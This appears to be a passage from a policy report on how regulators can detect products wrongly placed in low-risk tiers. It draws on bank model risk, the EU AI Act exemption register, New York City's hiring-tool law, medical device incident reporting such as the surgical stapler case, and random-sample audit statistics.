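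### Small models that fail together

A bank that scores models one at a time also misses what they have in common. The Federal Reserve advises banks to assess aggregate risk, including the risk that several models depend on the same assumption, data or method. Small risks can add up, as with the small farms whose combined pollution a regulator overlooks, but models can also all fail at once.

Suppose a bank has 40 models, each used to price a different $300 million loan portfolio. Each scores 1 for exposure and 3 for purpose, so all 40 are in the low tier. Together they cover $12 billion. A single model covering that amount would score 4 for exposure and be in the high tier.

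How much the bank could lose depends on whether the errors are related. If the typical error of each model (its standard deviation) is σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then the typical error in the total for n models is

$$\sigma\sqrt{n\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}$$

Suppose σ is $3 million, or 1% of each portfolio. If the errors are unrelated (ρ is 0), the typical error in the total is about $19 million, because many of the errors cancel out. If ρ is 0.5, the typical error is about $86 million. If all 40 models use the same unemployment forecast and their errors are perfectly correlated (ρ is 1), the typical error is $120 million.

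The best-known example comes from the mortgage crisis. At the start of 2008, many of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's credit models "substantially under-predicted credit losses", according to an FHFA report quoted by the agency's Office of Inspector General. By the time the models improved, the companies had acquired or guaranteed hundreds of billions of dollars in risky loans. These were not minor models, so the episode is evidence that many models can fail together, but not that low-tier models do.

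A bank can deal with a shared assumption by scoring the models that rely on it as if they were one model. It could then validate the unemployment forecast thoroughly and leave the 40 models in the low tier, which would take far less time than validating each of them. But it first has to know which models use the forecast, so its list of models needs to include the main assumptions and data sources of even immaterial models, as well as their names and owners.

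### Independent reassessment in the UK and Canada

British supervisors put more emphasis on having the tiers checked. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. A model's tier depends on its complexity as well as its materiality, and the regulator expects someone independent to reassess the tier as part of validation.

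An independent reviewer of the home-improvement model would probably ask why the bank had left out the $150 million that customers could still draw. The reviewer might accept the bank's reason, but someone other than the model's owner would have considered the question. However, if a bank reassesses tiers only when it validates models, and it validates low-tier models very rarely, it will also reassess their tiers very rarely. To catch under-classification, it needs to review tiers more often than it validates those models.

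Guideline E-23, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, is due to take effect in May 2027. It covers insurers as well as banks and includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. Institutions have to give each model a risk rating and match their controls to it. A bank operating in Canada and the United States could therefore have to rate a generative AI tool under E-23 that falls outside the US model guidance. CRA describes the international approaches as increasingly divergent.

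### What inspectors found

Published findings about low-rated models are scarce, partly because examiners rarely examine them. In early 2019 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had 420 models between them and placed 120 in their highest risk categories. The FHFA Office of Inspector General found that the agency had examined only 24 of those 120 in depth from 2014 to 2019. FHFA had an average of six examiners for the work, and officials blamed the budget. The inspector general rejected that explanation because the law lets FHFA charge the companies for the full cost of supervising them.

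If examiners reached a fifth of the riskiest models in six years, they were unlikely to correct many wrong ratings among the other 300. Fannie Mae accounted for 97 of the 120 riskiest models and Freddie Mac for 23, although the two companies do much the same business. The totals don't explain the difference. The companies may have had different models, counted them differently or used different thresholds for the highest risk rating.

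A later audit concerned models that FHFA itself uses to check the market-risk estimates of the Federal Home Loan Banks, 11 lenders that fund other financial institutions. FHFA expects these banks to update their model lists at least quarterly and to rate each model's risk. Yet the FHFA Office of Inspector General's *The Division of Federal Home Loan Bank Regulation Needs to Improve Controls* (2025) found that the responsible office had not updated its own list, which had no risk ratings, since 2018. The office had also suspended some comparisons of predictions with outcomes in 2021 and had not arranged an independent validation since 2022.

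An official blamed scarce resources and unusual market conditions. The official agreed that periodic validation was necessary but did not think the gap since 2022 was excessive, given the models' relative risk. That may be true, because the office uses the models to compare and question the lenders' estimates rather than to make investments. But the office had no ratings or recent performance tracking with which to check the claim. The auditors warned that errors in the models could go undetected.

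### Spending validators' time

Banks have a reasonable case for lighter duties. A month spent validating a model that forecasts demand for branch stationery leaves less time for checking the model that sets the bank's capital. Excessive checks can also delay useful tools. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, argued that outdated frameworks, particularly the 2011 guidance, were holding back AI for fraud detection and cyber defense, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has also called for lighter oversight of low-risk uses of AI.

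The objection is that validators are often the people who discover that a model matters more than its owner thought. While examining the data and talking to users, they may find a second department that relies on it. If the bank drops the validation, it loses the chance to discover this, as well as the test of the model's accuracy.

However, a bank can check a model's tier without validating the model. Suppose a full validation takes 200 hours, and it takes two hours to look up a model's current portfolio, list the teams that use its output and recalculate its score. A bank could then recheck 300 low-tier models in 600 hours, the time it takes to validate three. Checking a bank model's tier is much easier than checking that of a medical app or a hiring program, because the bank already has most of the facts in its own accounts and systems.

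A two-hour check won't find a flaw inside the model, and it will miss any use that nobody has recorded. It also covers only the tools on the bank's list, so the bank would miss the spreadsheet with the fixed loss rate unless it looked for important estimates that come from something it doesn't call a model.

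## Keeping a record of low-risk claims

An overseer needs a list of low-tier classifications before it can check them. Validators in a bank can compile one from the bank's systems, but a regulator cannot see inside the thousands of companies it oversees. If nobody tells it which products companies claim are low-tier, it can check only the ones it happens to hear about, which are not a random sample. Correcting for verification bias also requires the total number of low-tier cases, which a regulator without a list doesn't have.

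A list also helps a regulator interpret missing paperwork. Suppose the regulator finds a hiring program on sale with none of the documents that a high-risk system needs. The provider may have decided that the program has no listed use, claimed an exemption, or ignored the law, and the regulator can't tell which from outside. If providers have to register every exemption, the regulator can check the list and distinguish a claimed exemption from ignoring the law in a few minutes. A provider that relies on an unregistered exemption has broken a rule, even if the exemption was justified.

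### The file and the register entry

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts systems from the high-risk tier if they have a listed use but perform only a minor task. Before selling such a system, a provider that uses the exemption must write down its assessment and make an entry in an EU database. The assessment stays in the provider's files unless a national authority asks for it. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the assessment must explain why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition for the exemption applies and why, and why the system does not profile people. The European Commission says the provider bears the burden of proving that a condition is met.

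The database entry is much shorter, and lawmakers deleted two of its points in July 2026. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* gives the current list, while artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII* still shows the original wording of the deleted points.

| Point | Information in the entry | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Contact details of the provider and of anyone acting for it | Kept |
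| 4 | Trade name and any other reference that identifies the system | Kept |
| 5 | Intended purpose | Kept |
| 6 | The exemption condition or conditions that the provider relies on | Kept |
| 7 | A short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk | Deleted |
| 8 | Status, such as on the market, withdrawn or recalled | Kept |
| 9 | The member states where the system is available | Deleted |

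### The dispute over registration

In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to delete the duty to register exempted systems, which would have removed the entry altogether. It estimated that the amendments as a whole would save about €297 million to €433 million, but its explanatory memorandum gives no separate figure for registration.

The following month, the European Commission answered questions from national governments, including how authorities would monitor exemptions and prevent abuse without a register. In its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), the Commission replied that authorities could request the written assessment, override an exemption and impose fines, and that anyone who suspected a breach could complain. It added that providers of exempt systems would no longer risk punishment merely for failing to register.

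The case for less paperwork is reasonable. Lawmakers chose not to burden correctly exempted systems, such as a program that schedules interviews. The maker of such a system gains nothing from filling in a form, and a small company may not know the form exists.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by a European network of digital rights groups and eight other organisations, objected that authorities would not necessarily have known which providers had exempted themselves, so their power to request an assessment would have meant little. This objection seems stronger than the Commission's answer, because each of the Commission's safeguards relies on somebody first suspecting a particular system, which job applicants rarely have reason to do. The list has to include harmless systems too, because nobody knows in advance which exemptions are wrong.

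The Parliament and the member states kept registration. The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation calls it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but also says the requirements should be simpler and more proportionate. Lawmakers therefore deleted points 7 and 9. EDRi welcomed the decision to keep the register but criticised the cuts, which it expects to make systems harder to track across countries.

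Deleting the summary of grounds probably saves providers very little work. They must still write the full assessment, so summarising it would have taken perhaps an hour. The list of countries is more trouble to keep up to date, and for software sold online it might often have included every country.

### When the duty begins

The registration duty has applied on paper since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, but no provider can need the exemption until 2 December 2027. The amending regulation postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems to that later date for the listed uses. The postponement does not mention Section 5, which contains the registration duty. But the exemption is in Section 1, and until that section applies, no system is legally high-risk.

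The European Commission used the same reasoning in December 2025 about a different article. It said that duties outside the postponed sections might already apply but would have no practical effect until somebody was subject to them. For exempted systems, registration should therefore begin in practice on 2 December 2027. Similarly, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the power to re-examine exemptions, but there are no exemptions to re-examine yet.

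The register may also omit many older products from the start. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires a provider to register an exempted system *before* placing it on the market, but a program that went on sale in 2025 is already long past that point. The Act is unclear about whether its provider must register it later. The new duties mostly don't apply to high-risk systems launched before the deadline until their design changes significantly, so it would be odd to treat exempted systems more strictly. If older products stay out, the register will be almost empty at first and take years to reflect what is on the market. EDRi points out that the delay already gives providers of high-risk systems a reason to launch before the deadline.

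### Re-examining an exemption

Article 80 of the Act sets out what happens when an authority doubts an exemption. Suppose a provider has registered a CV database as a narrow procedural task, and an official notices that the company's website advertises a button for ranking candidates. Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, the procedure runs as follows:

1. If the authority has "sufficient reason" to think that the system is high-risk, it must evaluate the classification against the exemption's conditions and the Commission's guidelines.
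2. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with the high-risk rules and sets a deadline. The provider must correct every affected system that it has made available in the EU.
3. If people may be using the system in other countries, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states.
4. If the provider misses the deadline, it faces a fine, and the authority can restrict the product or take it off the market.

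Under this article, a provider that misclassifies a system by honest mistake is not fined if it corrects the error in time. But if the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk requirements, the provider faces a fine even if it then complies.

This distinction protects companies that misread a difficult rule and gives them less reason to hide errors they discover. It also weakens deterrence. For most breaches of a provider's duties, Article 99 caps the fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two, and the July 2026 regulation extends this lower cap to somewhat larger firms. A small provider with a turnover of €20 million therefore risks a fine of at most €600,000. If the authority checks 10% of exemptions and can prove the motive in half of the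 deliberate cases, the expected fine is at most €30,000. The provider in the earlier example would save €200,000 by choosing the low tier. If caught, it would also have to start paying for compliance, but it would have had to pay for that anyway.

The written assessment could help prove a motive if it contradicts the company's internal records. However, an authority that first sees the assessment two years after launch may be unable to tell whether the provider wrote it before or after launch. The deleted summary of grounds would have put the provider's reasoning on record at the start.

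The penalty for failing to register an exempted system is less clear because it depends on national law. Article 99 sets EU-wide maximum fines for a list of breaches, which includes failing to register a high-risk system but not failing to register an exempted one. However, the amending regulation lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, fine providers of the systems it supervises directly for breaking any applicable provision of the Act.

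### What an authority can learn from an entry

The entry for the CV database might now give the company's name and address, the product's name, a sentence about extracting and filing information from job applications, the words "narrow procedural task", and the status "on the market". Even with this little information, an authority can count the exemptions, draw a random sample, and see which conditions providers rely on most. It can search the stated purposes for words such as "score", "rank" or "match", and compare each entry with the product's website. Providers must keep their entries up to date, so an entry that hasn't changed since the company announced a major new feature is worth a closer look. Under Article 80, authorities must take the database into account when they carry out checks.

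The entry doesn't explain why the provider thinks the condition applies. The purpose and the condition may be enough for a clear case, such as a tool that checks lawyers' bar membership, but an official would have to request the assessment for a borderline case such as the searchable CV database. The entry also has no field for profiling, which automatically rules out the exemption, or for the number of people affected. Providers of high-risk systems must describe the data the system uses and its operating logic, but providers of exempted systems never had to.

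Without the list of countries, a national authority can't tell which entries concern its own market. The provider's address shows only where the company is based, which may be in another country. Suppose 30% of the registered products are on sale in a country. To get a random sample of 50 products on its own market, that country's authority would have to draw about 167 entries and ask each provider where the product is sold.

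An authority may not be able to tell from the entry whether it is responsible for the system. The AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. An exempted hiring tool could therefore fall to the AI Office or to a national authority depending on whose model it uses, but the entry has no field for the model. If a national authority suspects a problem with a system that the AI Office supervises, it must submit a reasoned request to the AI Office, which then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

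Entries for police, migration and border control systems contain even less. They go into a section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, and they show that the provider has claimed an exemption but not which condition it relies on. The article that lists the contents of these entries still refers to point 9, which no longer exists.

The largest gap is systems that never enter the register. A provider has to register only if it accepts that its system has a listed use and then claims the exemption. A provider that describes its CV-ranking program as general office software denies that the listed use applies, so it does not have to register. A provider acting in bad faith may well prefer this route because it leaves no record. To find such products, an authority would have to search app stores, advertisements and public contracts for software that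 appears to have a listed use, and then check which products are missing from both the high-risk and the exempted entries.

### New York City's missing register

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when nobody has to record a claim that the rules don't apply. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. It covers automated tools that score, classify or recommend job candidates and "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

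Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a program's score the same weight as an interview can therefore conclude that the law doesn't apply. The employer doesn't have to tell anyone that it uses the program or how it reached that conclusion.

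For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested the result by having 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or just under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers (95%) did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no automated tool, some may have decided in good faith that their tool fell outside the definition, and some may have ignored the law. The researchers could not tell these groups apart, and they coined the term "null compliance" for this situation. Among employers the law covered, the share that published an audit could have been anywhere from about 5% to 100%.

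The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often, so if a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The tools may have been fair, but Wright and colleagues suggest that the high ratios could partly reflect employers' discretion over whether the law covers their tools. An employer with a poor result has a reason to decide that it doesn't, and then nobody outside the company sees the audit.

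The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools. The city's hotline misrouted three quarters of the auditors' test calls on the subject. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance.

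The difference between one and 17 suggests that the department did not look very hard, and better training might fix that. But the auditors could only call their findings "potential" violations. A company's website may show that an audit report is missing, but not how much weight its recruiters give to a score.

With a register, employers that used a scoring tool but considered it outside the law could have filed one line naming the tool and the part of the definition it did not meet. The city would not have had to judge every tool in advance. The 373 employers would then have formed three groups, made up of those with no tool, those with a recorded claim and those that had failed to file. An inspector would still have needed evidence from inside a company to tell the first group from the third, but could have sampled the second immediately.

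### Federal inventories of AI

US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. The Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* lists purposes for which a use is presumed to be high-impact. High-impact uses need extra safeguards, including testing before deployment and an assessment of the likely effects. An agency can decide that a particular use is not high-impact even if its purpose is on the list.

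The inventory form has one answer for uses that were presumed high-impact but that the agency determined were not, and another for uses that the presumption never covered. A reviewer can start with the low classifications that were closest to being high-impact. The exempted entries in the EU's database allow the same approach. Unlike that database, the federal inventories also include ordinary low-risk uses, so a reviewer can look for uses that an agency should have presumed high-impact but didn't. It is easier for a government to list its own software this fully than for a regulator to list every AI product on a market.

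## Reading incident reports from low-risk products

Overseers rely heavily on incident reports from makers and users to learn whether low-tier products are hurting anyone, because a register shows only which products are in the tier. In the United States, the maker of a medical device that is exempt from premarket review still has to report serious incidents. If nobody outside the company examined the device before it went on sale, these reports may be the only sign that it is in the wrong class.

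### From user to regulator

Suppose a device injures a patient during an operation. The surgeon has to notice the problem, suspect the device rather than the patient's illness or their own technique, and tell the hospital or the maker. The maker then decides whether it must report the event, and if so it normally has 30 days to notify the FDA. Most reports go into a public database called MAUDE, where each has a product code and an event type such as death, injury or malfunction. An analyst who searches under the wrong code or type won't find the report.

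Many incidents are never reported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The surveys varied widely, so these averages are rough. They are also percentages of people rather than events, and someone who has filed one report may not have reported several other incidents.

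Manufacturers cause further losses and delays. *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study of more than 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Of these, 13.6% were late, and more than two thirds of the late ones arrived over six months after the manufacturer learned of the event.

Moderate losses at each step compound quickly. Suppose a device injures 1,000 people. Doctors notice 500 of the injuries, connect 250 of them with the device and tell the maker about 100. The maker reports half of those to the FDA, which therefore receives reports of 50 injuries, or 5% of the total, even though no step lost more than 60%.

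### What a small number of reports can mean

Let N be the number of times people use a product, h the chance of harm per use, and q the share of harms that reach the regulator as reports. The expected number of reports is

$$R = N \times h \times q$$

The regulator sees R but often knows neither N nor q. Two very different products can therefore produce the same record:

| | Product A | Product B |
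|---|---|---|
| Uses | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of harm per use | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 250 |
| People harmed | 40 | 400 |
| Share of harms reported | 50% | 5% |
| Reports | 20 | 20 |

Product B is 200 times as dangerous per use, but nobody could tell from the number of reports.

An empty database is also weak evidence of safety. If a product injures H people and each injury has an independent chance q of being reported, the chance of no reports is about $e^{-Hq}$. If q is 5%, a product that injured 60 people would have no reports about 5% of the time, so an analyst who finds none can be fairly confident that there were no more than about 60 injuries. If q is only 0.5%, that limit rises to about 600.

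The low number of incident reports for standalone medical software is hard to interpret. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 adverse event reports under the product codes for such software from 2015 to 2019, compared with 5.1 million for all devices. The software may have been safe, few people may have used it, or users may rarely have recognised a wrong result as a device failure.

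### Surgical staplers

Surgeons use internal staplers to cut through tissue and seal it with rows of staples, for example when they remove part of a bowel. If the staples don't form properly, the patient can bleed heavily or the bowel can leak.

The FDA put staplers in class I in 1988, together with other manual surgical instruments. Its *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2019) explains that staplers had been in common use for many years and that the agency believed its general rules for all devices were sufficient. In 1989 the FDA clarified that manual instruments made of traditional materials were exempt from premarket review, and in 1994 it included staplers in a broader exemption.

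Between January 2011 and March 2018, the FDA received more than 41,000 reports about staplers and staples for internal use. These included 366 reports of deaths, over 9,000 of serious injuries and over 32,000 of malfunctions. The totals combine two products in different classes, because the staples were already in class II. Most of the reports were filed under the product code for staples, but the FDA attributed many of the problems to the staplers, because a staple usually forms properly only if the stapler works and the surgeon uses it correctly.

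The FDA itself had put every stapler in class I, so this was a rule-level error. The reports involved many manufacturers, and the FDA found no distinct differences among the manufacturers in the causes of death.

The reports could not show how often staplers failed, so the FDA turned to 30 clinical studies. The share of patients affected by a malfunction ranged from 0 to 19.2% across the studies, with a median of 1.8%. About three quarters of the malfunctions had no major consequences for the patient. Some commenters on the FDA's proposal to move staplers to class II argued that it should consider the reports alongside the large number of operations. In its final order, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021), the FDA agreed that the risks must be weighed against the benefits but concluded that the general rules were not enough.

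### The reports outsiders could not see

The FDA had many more reports than the 41,000. Around 2000 it began a programme called alternative summary reporting, which let makers of certain devices leave some injuries and malfunctions out of the public database and instead send them to the agency in a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, the 2019 investigation that brought the programme to wide attention, quotes a former official who helped set it up. He said about 15 staff had been reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical, and that spreadsheets would make it easier to spot new problems or sudden increases.

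That was a sensible way to save reviewers' time, but it was poorly suited to finding an error in the classification rule. A fault that has been common since the product went on sale is neither new nor increasing, so reviewers could regard stapler failures as well understood without asking whether a device that failed so often belonged in class I.

In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000. After a stapler locked up during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski had searched the public database and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

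KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* reports that the FDA eventually disclosed over 56,000 additional malfunction reports from 2011 through 2018, bringing the total for those years to nearly 110,000, again for staplers and staples together. The count of 41,000 stops nine months earlier. If 1.8% of operations involved a malfunction, about 6 million operations would produce 110,000 malfunctions. If surgeons used staplers in more operations than that, some malfunctions probably never reached either database.

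The number of reports can depend heavily on the reporting rules. Medtronic, a leading maker of surgical staplers, lost its reporting exemption in mid-2017. Its public reports of staple injuries and malfunctions rose from about 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Announces Sweeping Plan To Review Safety Of Surgical Staplers*. A change in reporting is a much more likely explanation for the rise than an elevenfold increase in the danger of the staples.

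The FDA had evidence by 2004, when one of its officials, S. Lori Brown, published an article noting more than 5,100 summary reports in the programme's first 28 months of stapler filings. She called the 112 publicly reported deaths between 1994 and 2001 a "reason for concern", but staplers stayed in class I for 17 years after her article.

The investigation appeared on 7 March 2019, and the FDA wrote to doctors about stapler safety the next day. It proposed the move to class II in April, its advisory panel unanimously agreed in May, and the final order took effect on 8 October 2021. New internal staplers now need premarket review, which requires evidence that they work properly and that clinicians can use them correctly. Staplers for closing skin remain in class I.

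The timing suggests that publicity mattered, but it probably wasn't the only cause. The FDA's letter contained an analysis of seven years of reports, which the agency could hardly have prepared quickly, and the journalists had been requesting records since the previous September. RAPS credits both the agency's review and the press. Outsiders could still see deaths, which had to go into the public database, but they couldn't see the thousands of malfunction reports that would have shown a surgeon that a jammed stapler was part of a pattern.

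The FDA ended the programme in June 2019. It had taken in more than six million reports under 108 exemptions, according to MedTech Dive. Its replacement still allows summaries of malfunctions for more than 5,600 device types, or 87% of all types, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*. These summaries are public, but one covering 156 events appears as a single report with a note giving the number, so anyone who counts only entries will still undercount the malfunctions.

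*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats device and vaccine reporting as precedents for AI. It says the designers of a reporting system must specify which events to report, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the results. Staplers show why it matters who receives the results. Who must report matters for under-classification, because if only the makers of high-tier products have to report, a dangerous product in the low tier may produce no reports.

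### An exemption based on missing reports

In January 2021 the Department of Health and Human Services, of which the FDA is part, proposed to exempt 84 types of device from premarket review, including a ventilator for home use. Of these, 83 were class II and one was unclassified. The department justified the proposal by saying that the public database contained no adverse event reports for some of the devices and no reports of deaths for others.

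The department and the FDA withdrew the proposal in April. In their notice, *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID–19 Public Health Emergency* (FDA, 2021), they called the proposal's basis flawed and reported finding no evidence that the department had consulted the FDA. For 50 of the device types, the department had looked only for reports of deaths. One of these types had no death reports but had 52 injury reports and 13 malfunction reports. Whoever submits a report chooses its event type, so some deaths may also have been filed under another event type.

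Even zero reports would not have justified the exemptions. The FDA points out that people under-report incidents and that a device may have few reports because few units are on the market. Suppose doctors use a device 5,000 times, it harms one patient in 100, and 1% of harms lead to a report. It would harm 50 people and lead to an average of 0.5 reports, so there would be about a 61% chance that the database had no reports about it.

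Some failures also go unnoticed by the people who would have to report them. The notice mentions eye-pressure gauges, heart monitors and seizure monitors, whose wrong readings can contribute to bad medical decisions. These errors may never appear in the database, because a doctor who trusts a falsely normal reading does not know there is anything to report.

The record of class II devices also doesn't show what makers would sell without premarket review. These devices had generally gone through that review, which might partly explain a good record.

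Before exempting a class II device, the FDA normally considers several factors, including any history of misleading claims or inherent risks, and whether a change in the device would either matter little or be noticed by users before it caused harm. The department had not considered these factors. Politics may have played a part, since the proposal came in the last days of one administration and the next one withdrew it, but the statistical objections apply regardless.

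### Recalls and AI-enabled devices

A recall can reveal a dangerous device even if nobody has reported an injury, because makers sometimes find faults through their own testing. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 of the most serious US recalls from 2005 to 2009. Of the recalled devices, 80 had reached the market as substantially equivalent to an existing product, 21 had gone through full approval, and 8 had been exempt from review.

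Those numbers alone do not show which route is riskiest, because far more devices go through the equivalence route than through full approval. The figure for exempt devices may be low because most of them are harmless, or because their makers look less carefully for faults. A fair comparison would need the number of devices on each route and some measure of how closely companies monitor them.

A newer study helps to show how many problems incident data miss. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They searched MAUDE and makers' safety notices from 18 European countries.

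| Reports or notices found | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| In either source or both | 77 | 21 (27%) |
| In neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Devices with a report or notice were about ten times as likely to be recalled, but 22 of the 43 recalled devices had neither. An overseer who investigated only devices with a report or notice would have missed just over half of the recalled ones. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a similar pattern in a smaller group, where 26 of 40 recalled devices had no adverse event reports.

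Some of these gaps may have innocent explanations. Ren and colleagues matched records by the names of devices and makers, which can miss reports, and a company may recall a product before it hurts anyone. According to Healthcare Dive, another study found that about 43% of recalls of AI devices came within a year of authorisation, which may have left little time for reports to build up. The FDA had reviewed all these devices in some form, so the studies can't show how many faults go unnoticed in exempt software.

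### Harms that nobody reports

Incident reports work best when harm is frequent, visible and easy to attribute. Jams in surgical staplers meet all three conditions, yet the FDA took decades to change the staplers' class. Harm from AI is often harder to attribute. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, note that reports on AI-enabled devices rarely separate the AI's contribution from that of the hardware, the clinic's routines or the user.

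They also describe a program that predicted patients' health needs from how much their care cost, and systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were. A patient who missed out on extra help because of a low score would probably never have known that the score existed, and the doctor would have seen only a plausible number. The value of q in the formula for expected reports is then close to zero, so even millions of uses would produce almost no reports. Researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with measures of illness across groups of patients. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, miss dangerously low oxygen more often in Black patients, and this fault is also hard to see in a single reading.

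Telling doctors to report more would not reveal such errors, because an individual doctor has no way to notice them. An editorial published with the study of late reports, quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), calls for active surveillance using data from routine care. Investigators would look for harm in patients' records without waiting for a complaint, and could count how many people had used the device. In November 2026 the patient-safety organisation ECRI said it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals, and was looking for hospitals to help develop a method, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Hospital records would be much less useful for checking a class I app that patients use at home without telling their doctors.

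## Auditing a random sample of the low tier

An overseer that waits for incident reports learns little about products whose harm goes unnoticed. It can look for such products itself by picking low-tier ones at random and checking whether they belong there. The procedure has five steps:

1. List everything in the tier, so that every product has a chance of selection.
2. Draw the sample with random numbers. Staff should not replace a product because its file is missing or its maker doesn't answer, since those products may be the likeliest to be in the wrong tier.
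3. Have an assessor classify each product without seeing its present tier. The assessor could guess the answer if every product came from the low tier, so the overseer should mix in some from the high tier.
4. Estimate the low tier's error rate from the wrong placements, and calculate how far off the estimate could be.
5. Act on the result. The overseer moves misplaced products up, looks for what they have in common, and decides whether to audit more or change the rule. It should settle in advance what error rate would trigger each response, because an awkward result is easy to explain away afterwards.

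### How many systems to check

The overseer in the earlier example has 870 systems in its low tier, and 20 of them are dangerous. Assume for now that an audit always recognises a dangerous system. The chance that the first system drawn is harmless is 850 out of 870. If it is, 849 of the remaining 869 are harmless, and so on. The chance that a sample of n systems contains no dangerous ones is therefore

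$$\frac{850}{870}\times\frac{849}{869}\times\cdots\times\frac{851-n}{871-n}$$

A 2% sample is 17 systems. Each draw has a chance of about 0.977 of missing the dangerous systems, and multiplying the 17 chances gives 0.67, so the audit finds no dangerous systems about two times in three. With a sample of 120, the product falls to just under 0.05, so the overseer has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

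A real overseer doesn't know that there are 20, so it needs to know what a clean audit rules out. If a share p of a very large tier is dangerous, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true error rate were above 3/n, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of n items would be less than 5%.

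| Systems audited | Chance of finding none of the 20 | Dangerous systems found, on average | Upper bound after a clean audit (3/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 67% | 0.4 | 18%, or about 150 systems |
| 50 | 30% | 1.1 | 6%, or about 52 systems |
| 120 | 5% | 2.8 | 2.5%, or about 22 systems |
| 200 | 0.5% | 4.6 | 1.5%, or about 13 systems |

The rule slightly overstates the bound for a tier of only 870 systems, but the first row still shows that an overseer could truthfully report no errors from a 2% audit when 150 systems were in the wrong tier.

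Suppose the audit of 120 systems finds three dangerous ones. The estimated error rate is 2.5%, or about 22 systems, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 60 systems. The overseer can now correct for verification bias, which was impossible while nobody had checked the low tier. The corrected estimate of sensitivity is 79%, close to the true 80%, although the interval runs from about 56% to 95%.

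### Sampling near the line

The overseer can find more errors with the same number of audits if it samples heavily where errors are likely, such as among systems that narrowly missed the high tier. Suppose 170 of the 870 systems are borderline and contain 16 of the 20 dangerous ones. Auditing 28 borderline systems gives a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous system. If the overseer audits 90 borderline systems and 30 others, it can expect to find eight or nine dangerous systems, compared with fewer than three in a simple random sample of 120.

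The overseer must then make a separate estimate for each group. If it finds eight errors among the 90 borderline systems and none among the 30 others, the estimate for the tier is 8/90 of 170, or about 15. Dividing the eight errors by all 120 audits and applying that rate to the whole tier would give 58, which is far too high. The 30 clean audits are also weak evidence about the 700 systems in the second group. By the rule of three, the error rate there could still be as high as 10%, or 70 systems. The overseer can't ignore that group, because a provider that wants to avoid an audit has an incentive to describe its product as far from the line.

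### What 120 audits cost

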